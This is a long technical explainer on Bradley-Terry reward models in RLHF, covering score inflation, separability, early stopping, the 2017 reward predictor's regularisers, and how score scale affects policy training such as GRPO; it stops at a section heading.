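# Bradley-Terry reward models: fitting scores to pairwise comparisons, limiting score inflation, and handling inconsistent preferences

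## The Bradley-Terry likelihood and why its scores can grow without limit

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single number, its score, and developers train it to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most developers turn these picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first worked out for chess tournaments in the 1920s.

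The formula makes the probability of a pick depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so the general level of the scores is arbitrary. If the picks never contradict one another, widening the gap between the picked and rejected responses always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best.

### From picks to scores

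*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model, which maps the model's internal state at the last token of the response to a single number. For each comparison, the network scores the chosen and rejected responses, a loss function computes an error from the two scores, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, the network can score any response, including the vast majority that no rater saw.

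Some projects have raters give each response a mark from 1 to 5. The main reason to collect pairwise comparisons instead is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, make the same point about students and job candidates, and add that people have trouble staying consistent over a long series of judgements. A mark of 4 may mean different things to different raters, or to the same rater at different times, whereas choosing between two texts requires no shared scale.

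Pairs carry less information, though. As Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to beat the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. The loss has the same limit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it specifies which response should score higher for a given prompt, but does not directly show whether either is good. Interfaces often let raters record how much better the winner is, and Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale for this, but the developers still reduced the answers to a binary choice before training the reward model.

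### Thurstone, Zermelo and the shape of the noise

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the first model of this kind in 1927. In his model, each item produces a sensation equal to its true value plus a normally distributed random error, and the person picks the item that produces the stronger sensation. Zermelo, working separately on chess, gave each player a positive strength and set the probability that a player wins to that player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. His paper, which most authors date to 1929, had little immediate influence. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects these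 derivations and many others.

Thurstone's procedure yields exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and so Zermelo's formula, if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (the limiting distribution for the largest of many random quantities) instead of a normal one. The difference between two errors then follows a logistic distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 interpretation in which a sensation that averages many small stimuli has normal noise, while a sensation set by the strongest stimulus has extreme-value noise, typically Gumbel.

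The choice between logistic and normal noise seldom matters in practice. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Hal Stern to the same effect. The models differ in how they treat near-unanimous preferences. A 7-in-10 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85 under logistic noise and 0.52 under standard normal noise. If we stretch the normal scale so that these two agree, a 99-in-100 preference gives a gap of 4.6 on the logistic scale and about 3.8 on the normal one. Both models require an infinite gap to reach a probability of 1, so switching noise distributions does not stop scores from growing without limit.

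The randomness in a Bradley-Terry reward model can be interpreted as variation between raters. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe a version in which each response has a fixed value, and each rater adds a personal bias to each value and then chooses without any randomness. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters. A probability of 0.7 then means that seven in ten raters would choose the first response, and the score gap measures how widely raters agree, not necessarily how strongly any of them feels. Sun and colleagues note that the randomness can also be placed in each individual judgement, which gives the same formula.

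### The probability, the loss and the gradient

Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt, and g for the gap s(A) − s(B). The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A over B) = σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half. Zermelo's playing strengths are the exponentials of the scores, so that P(A over B) is also e^s(A) divided by e^s(A) + e^s(B).

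The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds of exactly g, which is the most useful way to read a gap. The model therefore assumes that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If raters favour A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the model must predict 6 to 1 for A over C, whatever raters would actually choose for that pair.

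Training maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to all the observed picks together. Equivalently, it minimises the negative logarithm. For one comparison, with g now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

L = −ln σ(g) = ln(1 + e^(−g)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate and takes away some of the mystery. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is

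dL/dg = −(1 − σ(g)).

The quantity in brackets is the probability that the model currently gives to the option the rater did not choose. A step of gradient descent widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to this probability, which is small when the model already favors the rater's choice and approaches 1 when it strongly favors the other option. The probability never reaches zero at any finite gap, and no single comparison ever reduces its own gap. In a network, the same factor multiplies the difference between the two scores' gradients with respect to the weights.

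### Expected wins equal observed wins

Statisticians usually fit one free score per item, such as a chess player or a tennis player, with no network involved. That simpler case shows what the likelihood asks for. Add up the derivatives for item i over all its comparisons. Each win contributes 1 minus the predicted probability of winning, and each loss takes away that probability, so the total is the number of wins minus the number of wins the model expected. At the maximum of the likelihood this is zero for every item:

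wins of i = sum over opponents j of n(i, j) × σ(s(i) − s(j)),

with n(i, j) the number of times raters compared i with j. Hamilton and colleagues use the name "retrodictive criterion" for this condition, since a model that meets it reproduces the record it came from. They show that it nearly pins the model down. Among all sets of win probabilities that satisfy it, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, so in that sense they assume the least beyond the win totals.

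Zermelo solved these equations by repeated substitution. He divided each item's wins by a sum that depends on the current strengths, took the result as the item's new strength, and repeated the process. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) recount in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the likelihood rises at every pass and that, if a finite answer exists, the procedure reaches it from any positive starting point, though often slowly.

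In a balanced design, where every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank items by total wins. If item i has a higher score than item k, then i has a better chance than k of beating each third item, and a better than even chance of beating k. Its expected number of wins is therefore higher than k's. Expected and observed wins are equal under the fitted scores, so i also has more observed wins.

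The two can disagree when the schedule is uneven. Suppose X wins 5 of 10 comparisons with S, Y wins 5 of 10 with W, and S wins 8 of 10 with W. X and Y have identical records but were never compared with each other. The fit puts X level with S and Y level with W, and sets S above W by ln 4, about 1.39. It gives X an 80% chance of beating Y because X's record came against a stronger opponent.

When the number of comparisons between each pair of items is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose three comparisons favor A over B, B over C and C over A. If every rater reverses their pick, each item still has one win, so the scores don't change.

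### Two freedoms: the offset and the gap

The offset is a constant added to all scores for one prompt. It cancels in every difference, so comparisons within that prompt cannot determine it, no matter how many there are. When each item's score is a separate parameter, the offset can be set by convention. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the two usual conventions, making the scores sum to zero or setting one reference item to zero. Even without a convention, gradient descent on these scores does not change the offset, since each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount.

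Reward models have no such convention. Each prompt has its own offset, but all prompts share one set of weights, so an update that widens a gap between scores on one prompt can shift the level of the scores on another. This shift does not affect the loss. If an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the cooking answer is not necessarily better. Only comparisons across prompts could link the two levels. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting some, but people usually compare responses to the same prompt.

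By contrast, the data can determine the gap, depending on how often raters contradict the ranking. Suppose there are only two items. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the expected-wins equation is 7 = 10 × σ(g), so the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap g is ln(7/3), about 0.85. If A wins all 10, the equation is 10 = 10 × σ(g), which has no finite solution.

The table gives the average loss per comparison for these two records at several gaps.

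| Gap | Predicted probability that A wins | Average loss if A won 10 of 10 | Average loss if A won 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 3.000 |

With the unanimous record, the loss falls all the way down the column but never reaches zero. With the 7-to-3 record, it reaches a minimum at a gap of 0.85 and then rises. If a fraction q of the picks go against A, the average loss at gap g is ln(1 + e^(−g)) + qg. The first term shrinks as the gap grows, while the second increases at rate q. With a unanimous record q is zero, so only the first term remains and a larger gap always lowers the loss.

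So a few contrary picks are enough to keep the gap between scores finite. With one contrary pick in ten, the fitted gap is ln 9, about 2.2. With one in a hundred it is 4.6, and with one in a thousand, 6.9. The loss also changes very little once the gap is large. When all ten picks agree, widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 per comparison. Those gaps imply odds of about 150 to 1 and 22,000 to 1, and ten picks are too few to distinguish between them.

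Score inflation, meaning scores that grow larger than the comparisons justify, can therefore happen in two ways. The offset can drift, or the gaps between scores can widen, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

### The condition for finite scores

With more than two items, whether the likelihood has a finite maximum depends on the whole pattern of wins. L. R. Ford showed in 1957, in a result Fang and colleagues restate, that there is a single finite maximum, up to a constant added to every score, if and only if every split of the items into two groups meets one condition. Some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from every item to every other.

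To prove one direction, suppose one group has beaten the other but never lost to it. Adding the same amount to every score in the unbeaten group improves the fit of every comparison between the groups and doesn't affect comparisons within either group. Each further increase improves the fit again, so the scores can grow without limit. If the two groups never met, the same shift doesn't change the likelihood, so the data don't determine the distance between the groups.

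A single unbeaten item violates the condition. Its score goes to infinity even if raters often disagree about the other items, whose relative scores can then be finite. Similarly, the score of an item that never won goes to minus infinity. In the extreme case, the data are separable, meaning that some assignment of scores ranks every comparison correctly. Doubling all of those scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every comparison.

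A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can satisfy Ford's condition by itself. Suppose each pair is compared once. However we split the three items into two groups, each group has a win over the other. Every item wins one of its two comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The same happens if each pair is compared ten times and the same item wins all ten. The ten wins for A over B alone would send the gap between their scores to infinity, but with the rest of the cycle included, the fitted gap is zero.

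Suppose the comparisons form an uneven cycle in which A beats B in all 10 of their comparisons, B beats C in all 10 of theirs, and C beats A in their only comparison. Without C's win, the data are separable and the scores grow without limit. With it, the expected-wins equations give a gap of about 2.21 between A and B, the same between B and C, and 4.42 between A and C. All three gaps are finite only because of one vote in 21, and they would be the same whether that vote was a considered judgement or a misclick.

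Finite scores therefore don't show that the model describes the raters well. In the balanced cycle, the raters were unanimous on every pair, but the fitted model gives each option a 50% chance of being picked. The scores are finite because no set of scores could rank the options in a way that matched every pick.

### Why language-model data are nearly always separable

Public chatbot leaderboards easily satisfy Ford's condition because each model is compared so often that it loses sometimes. Sun and colleagues cite one leaderboard that had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

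Reward model data are very different. The items are responses, and a typical data set compares each response with one other, once. Sun and colleagues put this at N/2 comparisons for N responses, but reliably estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. If we fitted a separate score to each response, the gap between the winner and loser in every pair would be infinite, and scores from different pairs could not be compared.

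This is why developers need a network that computes scores from the text. Comparisons on one prompt then inform the scores on another, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's results from its line-up. This sharing can bring contradictions back. If raters prefer the longer answer on one prompt and the shorter answer on another, a model that could only count words would fit a finite weight for length.

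A large network is less constrained. A scoring function that can assign any value to each distinct response can rank every pick correctly unless the picks are inconsistent, meaning that the same pair received opposite picks or that the picks among responses to one prompt form a cycle. Neither can happen when each response appears in only one comparison, or when a rater ranks several responses from best to worst and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. Networks with billions of weights come close to this flexibility on data sets of ordinary size, so for them the data are separable, or very nearly. The exceptions are data sets in which several raters judged the same pair and disagreed.

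Scores can grow without limit even when raters as a group are divided. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the raters' true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If 70% of raters would choose A over B, and one set of scores can match this and the true probabilities for all other pairs, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.85. But when a pair has only one pick from one rater, the winner has 100% of the recorded picks. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that even when the rater found the winner barely better, the loss uses a target probability of 1 for the recorded pick, which only an infinite gap can produce.

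*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single comparison can produce an infinite score gap. In its example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first is compared with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The fit estimates the gap between the first and second options well. The first option beats the third with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted gap between them plus infinity. With probability 0.27 it loses, the gap is minus infinity, and the third option gets the highest score of all. The paper also shows that more data do not help if the extra comparisons all go to pairs that already have plenty. A reward model is in roughly the same position, because its new comparisons mostly concern new responses rather than those with too few comparisons.

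### What early stopping hides

In practice, reward models' scores stay finite because nobody trains the models to the minimum of the loss. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Zhu and colleagues cite an observation from OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models that the loss on held-out comparisons can rise after the first epoch.

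The table above suggests why. If a network ranks every training pair correctly but only 70% of unseen pairs, and all its gaps are the same size, its training loss follows the column for 10 wins in 10 and its loss on unseen pairs follows the column for 7 in 10. As the gaps grow past 0.85, the training loss keeps falling, but the loss on unseen pairs starts to rise because the network becomes overconfident, even though its ranking of those pairs has not changed. Real gaps vary in size, and a second epoch can also worsen the ranking, so this is only part of the explanation, but growth in the gaps alone is enough to produce the symptom.

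Early stopping is effective because score gaps grow slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. With gradient steps of size one, a single free gap starting at zero takes about 8 steps to reach 2, about 150 to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The gaps in a network do not grow at exactly this rate, because each update moves many scores at once and popular optimisers enlarge small gradients, but a short run generally ends while the gaps are still moderate.

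On separable data, the size of these moderate gaps depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting weights, though the gaps are easily mistaken for estimates. Two developers with identical comparisons can therefore end up with scores on quite different scales. Getting a finite optimum that does not depend on when training stops requires adding something to the likelihood, such as a prior that assumes normally distributed scores. Fageot and colleagues prove that this prior always yields exactly one finite solution.

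## The 2017 reward predictor for games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley-Terry likelihood into deep reinforcement learning and already added several terms and techniques to it. The goal was to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it, such as a robot doing a backflip. Earlier work had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems or with hand-coded features. The 2017 system used neural networks for both the reward model, which the paper calls a reward predictor, and the policy, which here chooses a game character's moves or a robot's actions instead of words.

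Three processes run in parallel. The policy acts in the game or simulator and learns to increase its predicted reward. The system shows a rater pairs of short clips from this behaviour. The predictor trains on the rater's answers, which changes the rewards the policy receives. Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When the team collected them all at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

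### Rewards summed over a clip

Each clip lasts one to two seconds, or 25 time steps in the Atari games. The predictor gives every step a reward, and the clip's score is the sum. With r₁ and r₂ for the predicted rewards in the two clips,

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂).

The sum has no discounting, so the timing of a good event within a clip doesn't matter. The two clips have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preference. Since raters compare clips from anywhere in a game, there is one such offset for the whole game, whereas a language model's reward model has one per prompt.

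A consistent rater's picks carry no direct information about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Comparing sums of rewards recovers some of the missing information. If a rater prefers one large event to nine small ones, but prefers eleven small ones to the large one, the large event must be worth between 9 and 11 times as much as a small one. These choices bound the ratio but not the overall scale, because doubling every reward preserves all the rankings.

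Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The system discarded "can't tell" answers and recorded a tie as half a pick for each clip, with the loss −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P). This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, where it is ln 2, or 0.693. A tie therefore pulls two scores together, which a pick for the higher-scoring clip never does. But ties don't stop scores from growing if some reward function gives tied clips equal sums and ranks all the other pairs correctly. Doubling that function's rewards keeps the gaps between tied clips at zero and widens the other gaps, which lowers the loss.

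In most of the experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true game reward, so that they could run many experiments cheaply. The true rewards agree with every answer such a program gives, so maximizing the likelihood alone would have let the gaps between predicted scores grow without limit.

### Three predictors and one average

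The system trained three predictors, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each predictor's rewards had an arbitrary offset and scale, so the predictor with the largest scale would have had the most influence on a plain average. The team therefore normalised each predictor's rewards separately before averaging across the three.

The system also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. Disagreement was a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than picking them at random. Ibarz and colleagues later found no improvement over random picking, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed updates to the reward model.

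### What a few thousand comparisons achieved

The robot experiments covered eight simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move to the right. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better than synthetic ones. Raters had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright.

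Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to the baseline on BeamRider and Pong. They approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level. On Enduro, a racing game, human raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent beat the baseline. The human curves come from a single run per task, so I would not give much weight to small differences between them.

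The team also trained behaviours that had no existing reward function. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to rate. A two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers rated the comparisons for these behaviours themselves.

### A penalty on weights is not a penalty on scores

Christiano and colleagues describe three changes to the basic method that they found helpful in early experiments: the ensemble, a penalty on squared network weights, and an allowance for random answers. In some domains they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For the Atari predictors, it switched off half the units in the image-processing layers at a time.

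The weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For each predictor, the team held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and adjusted λ to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. According to Ibarz and colleagues, λ rises when the held-out loss is above this range and falls when it is below.

This rule restrains the gaps only when large gaps come with overfitting. In the earlier example, the network ranks every training pair correctly but only 70% of unseen pairs, and all gaps are the same size. The loss ratio is 1.1 when the network gives its preferred option a probability of 0.55, and 1.5 when it gives 0.66. The rule would hold the network in that range, a little below the 0.70 that matches its accuracy on unseen pairs. If the network ranked unseen pairs perfectly too, both losses would fall together, the ratio would stay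 at 1, and λ would keep shrinking while the gaps grew.

A fixed λ above zero would keep the gaps finite, since an infinite gap needs infinite weights, but it would control scores only loosely. In a network with three layers of weights, a standard activation function and no constant terms, raising every weight by 26% doubles every score. That raises the weight penalty by 59%, whereas a penalty on squared scores would rise by 300%. The Atari predictors also used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, so scaling the weights just before it doesn't change the scores.

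The two penalties also treat the offset differently. A network can shift all its scores by changing one constant in its last layer, and a weight penalty does little or nothing to discourage this. A penalty on squared scores is lowest when the scores are centred on zero. Ibarz and colleagues kept the adaptive weight penalty and added a loss proportional to the square of the predicted rewards, which they describe as a zero-mean Gaussian prior.

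### Assuming that one answer in ten is random

Under the plain model, a rater almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise flips a coin:

P = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap).

The random-answer term keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the effect of a single wrong label. Suppose clip A leads clip B by 5 and the rater picks B by mistake. The plain loss for that label is 5.01, and its slope, which sets how hard training pulls the two scores back together, is 0.99. With the random-answer term, the loss is 2.88 and the slope is 0.11. At a lead of 10, the plain loss is 10, but the adjusted loss is only 3.00, which is its maximum, and its slope is below 0.001, so the label has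 almost no effect on training.

The drawback is that it also ignores a correct label when the predictor is confidently wrong. A contrary label shifts the scores most when the lead is about 1.5, and less as the lead grows beyond that.

None of this limits the gap on separable data. As the gap grows, the adjusted probability still rises and the loss still falls, but towards −ln 0.95, or 0.051, instead of zero. At large gaps the slope is about 5% smaller than under the plain loss, so the gap grows only slightly more slowly.

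When the picks contain contradictions, the random-answer term widens the fitted gap. If A wins 90% of its comparisons with B, the plain fit gives odds of 9 to 1, a gap of ln 9. With the term, σ(gap) must be (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 0.944, which gives odds of 17 to 1, a gap of ln 17.

| Share of picks for A | Fitted gap, plain model | Fitted gap, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
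| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | infinite |
| 99% | 4.60 | infinite |

From 95% upwards no finite gap fits best, because the term already accounts for up to 5% contrary picks as slips. In the plain model, one contrary vote in a hundred was enough to keep a gap finite. Here it is not. (Label smoothing, which softens the recorded pick instead of the prediction, does set a finite best gap.)

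If raters really do answer at random 10% of the time, the wider gap, 2.83, is the better estimate, because a 90% record then means that they would choose A 94% of the time when paying attention. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments with human raters. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time gets only 5% of clear-cut pairs wrong, since half the random answers are right, so the assumption is at the low end of that range. Some of the observed mistakes were presumably on close pairs, though, where the logistic curve already allows for them.

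There is less evidence on whether the term improves the trained agents. The 2017 paper reports six ablations, each removing or changing one part of the method, but none removes the random-answer term. The ablations also used synthetic answers, which contain no mistakes, so removing the term would not have tested whether it helps with mistaken answers. Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to synthetic answers with the term in place. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

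### Rescaling rewards after training

Before passing rewards to the policy, Christiano and colleagues shifted them to a mean of zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them reuse learning settings tuned for the real game rewards. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05 and repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps of play.

Normalising removes a drifting offset and undoes inflation that multiplies all rewards by the same factor, but it can't correct uneven inflation. Suppose three moments in a game have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring rewards are 1.22 apart. If clips containing the third moment never lose a comparison and its reward drifts up to 10, the same scaling leaves only 0.22 between the first two. The policy then gains much less reward from reaching the second moment instead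 of the first, although the comparison between them hasn't changed. After rescaling, the difference between two clips' summed rewards also no longer equals the fitted log-odds.

### What language-model developers kept

Shifting or rescaling the scores has lasted better than the other measures. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which shared three authors with the 2017 paper, normalised rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over text from the original language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. OpenAI's instruction-following paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), did the same with responses written by its raters. The last two papers describe only a shift, which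 sets the average score without changing the differences between scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes "whitening" the scores, which divides them by their standard deviation, before using them to train the policy.

A reproduction of the 2020 pipeline shows why the shift is useful. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the same data with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the mean score on validation data averaged 0.9 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores within each model varied much less, averaging 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After one epoch, the models therefore had similar scales but different offsets.

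The language-model losses left out the random-answer term. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four texts and used the plain multi-option version of the formula. Later projects used the plain pairwise loss or, in *Llama 2*, a variant with margins, and Lambert's current textbook code also omits the term. Raters had not become more reliable, as the researchers in the 2019 project agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices. Work on robots and games often leaves the term out too. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) uses the same clip-based predictor without assuming a known error rate, and *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) still sums rewards over clips but uses the plain formula.

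The 2019 project also turned dropout off, as did Huang and colleagues, who wanted the same setting in all their training stages. The 2022 project dropped ties from the data, which removed the only labels that train the model to give both options the same score. Developers mostly relied on stopping after one epoch instead of using the adaptive weight penalty. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that can shrink all weights by a small fraction at each step but does not adjust this shrinkage in response to the validation loss.

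None of these papers explains why the random-answer term was dropped. My guess is that training for only one epoch made it less necessary. The 2017 team trained its Atari predictors for 200 epochs before the policy started learning. Ibarz and colleagues began with 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, which is about 1,600 passes over the 500 labelled pairs that started their full schedule. Their reduced schedules started with even fewer pairs. With that much repetition, a flexible network can memorise a wrong label unless something keeps the penalty for ignoring it small. A single pass uses each label only once, but the network can still overfit if the same responses appear in many pairs. In the 2022 project, raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and when the developers shuffled the resulting pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. They fixed this by putting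 all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

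## When the size of the scores matters for the policy trained on them

Inflated scores do no harm in best-of-n sampling, the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Doubling every score, adding a constant or stretching only the top of the scale doesn't change which response scores highest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this procedure, however it spaces the scores.

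Reinforcement learning is different, because the policy trains on the scores themselves and usually pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### How a gap turns into probability

In the standard set-up, the developer maximises the policy's average score minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y. For one prompt, the best possible policy is

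π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. The objective for any policy works out as a constant minus β times that policy's divergence from π*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so nothing beats π*.

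Adding the same offset to every score multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the offset cancels. The gap between two scores still matters, because the odds of writing A instead of B are the starting odds times e^(gap/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a gap of 4 multiplies them by 54.6. Only the ratio s/β appears in the formula, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

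Suppose the starting model writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and A has the higher score. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes A 45% of the time if the gap between the scores is 2, 86% if it is 4 and 99.7% if it is 8. As the previous sections showed, gaps can easily differ this much just because of how long the reward model was trained.

Inflation at the top of the scale matters even when the scores really are log-odds. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that raters prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, but the scores differ by 2.3, which with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. The paper proposes replacing each score s with ln σ(s − s_ref), where s_ref is the score of a good reference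 answer to the same prompt. This reduces the factor to 1.01. Subtracting s_ref is essential because the arbitrary offset in the scores would affect a curved transformation, though it doesn't affect the original formula.

This transformation keeps the order of the responses to each prompt, so it would not change the results of best-of-n sampling, but it did change the results of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons at several penalty strengths. Policies trained on the transformed scores had higher win rates at the same divergence from the starting model. In the experiment that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on raw scores got worse once they had moved far enough from the starting model.

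### What rescaling removes

Normalising the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues and *Llama 2* did, removes any factor common to all the scores. *Llama 2* did this partly to balance the scores with the divergence penalty. The penalty strength can then be interpreted in terms of standard deviations. *Llama 2* set it to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.01, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the optimal odds by e^100. Training almost certainly ends long before the policy reaches those odds, so the size of the scores also matters because it affects how fast the policy changes during training.

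Ziegler and colleagues used a second safeguard in some experiments. Runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at quite different divergences, so the team adjusted β by up to 2% per update until the divergence reached a chosen target. If all the scores doubled, β would settle at twice its old value and the optimal policy would not change.

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, rescales scores separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and each response's training signal is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes both the offset and the scale of the scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that in a group of two, the signal is always +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, so only their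 order matters. A gap of 0.01 then has the same effect as a gap of 5, which removes the effect of inflation but also gives a near-tie as much influence as a clear win. The policy GRPO settles on does not follow the exponential formula above. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the ordinary reward term and makes the policy depend on the scale of the scores again.

In larger groups, uneven inflation still affects the training signal. Suppose four responses have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The response with a score of 2 is above the mean of 1.5, and its signal is +0.45, so training makes it more likely. If the best response's score drifts up to 10, the mean rises to 3.25 and the signal for the response with a score of 2 becomes −0.32. Training now makes that response less likely, although the order of the four responses hasn't changed.

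Scale also matters when developers add several rewards together before normalising the total, because the reward with the widest spread dominates the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the individual rewards can change which policies GRPO favours, so it normalises each reward separately. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no marks with a reward model's unbounded scores and puts both on a common scale. Before training, it measures each reward's average and spread on responses from the starting policy, then keeps those values fixed, because statistics that shifted during early training made the updates unstable.

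### Unanimous labels and direct preference optimisation

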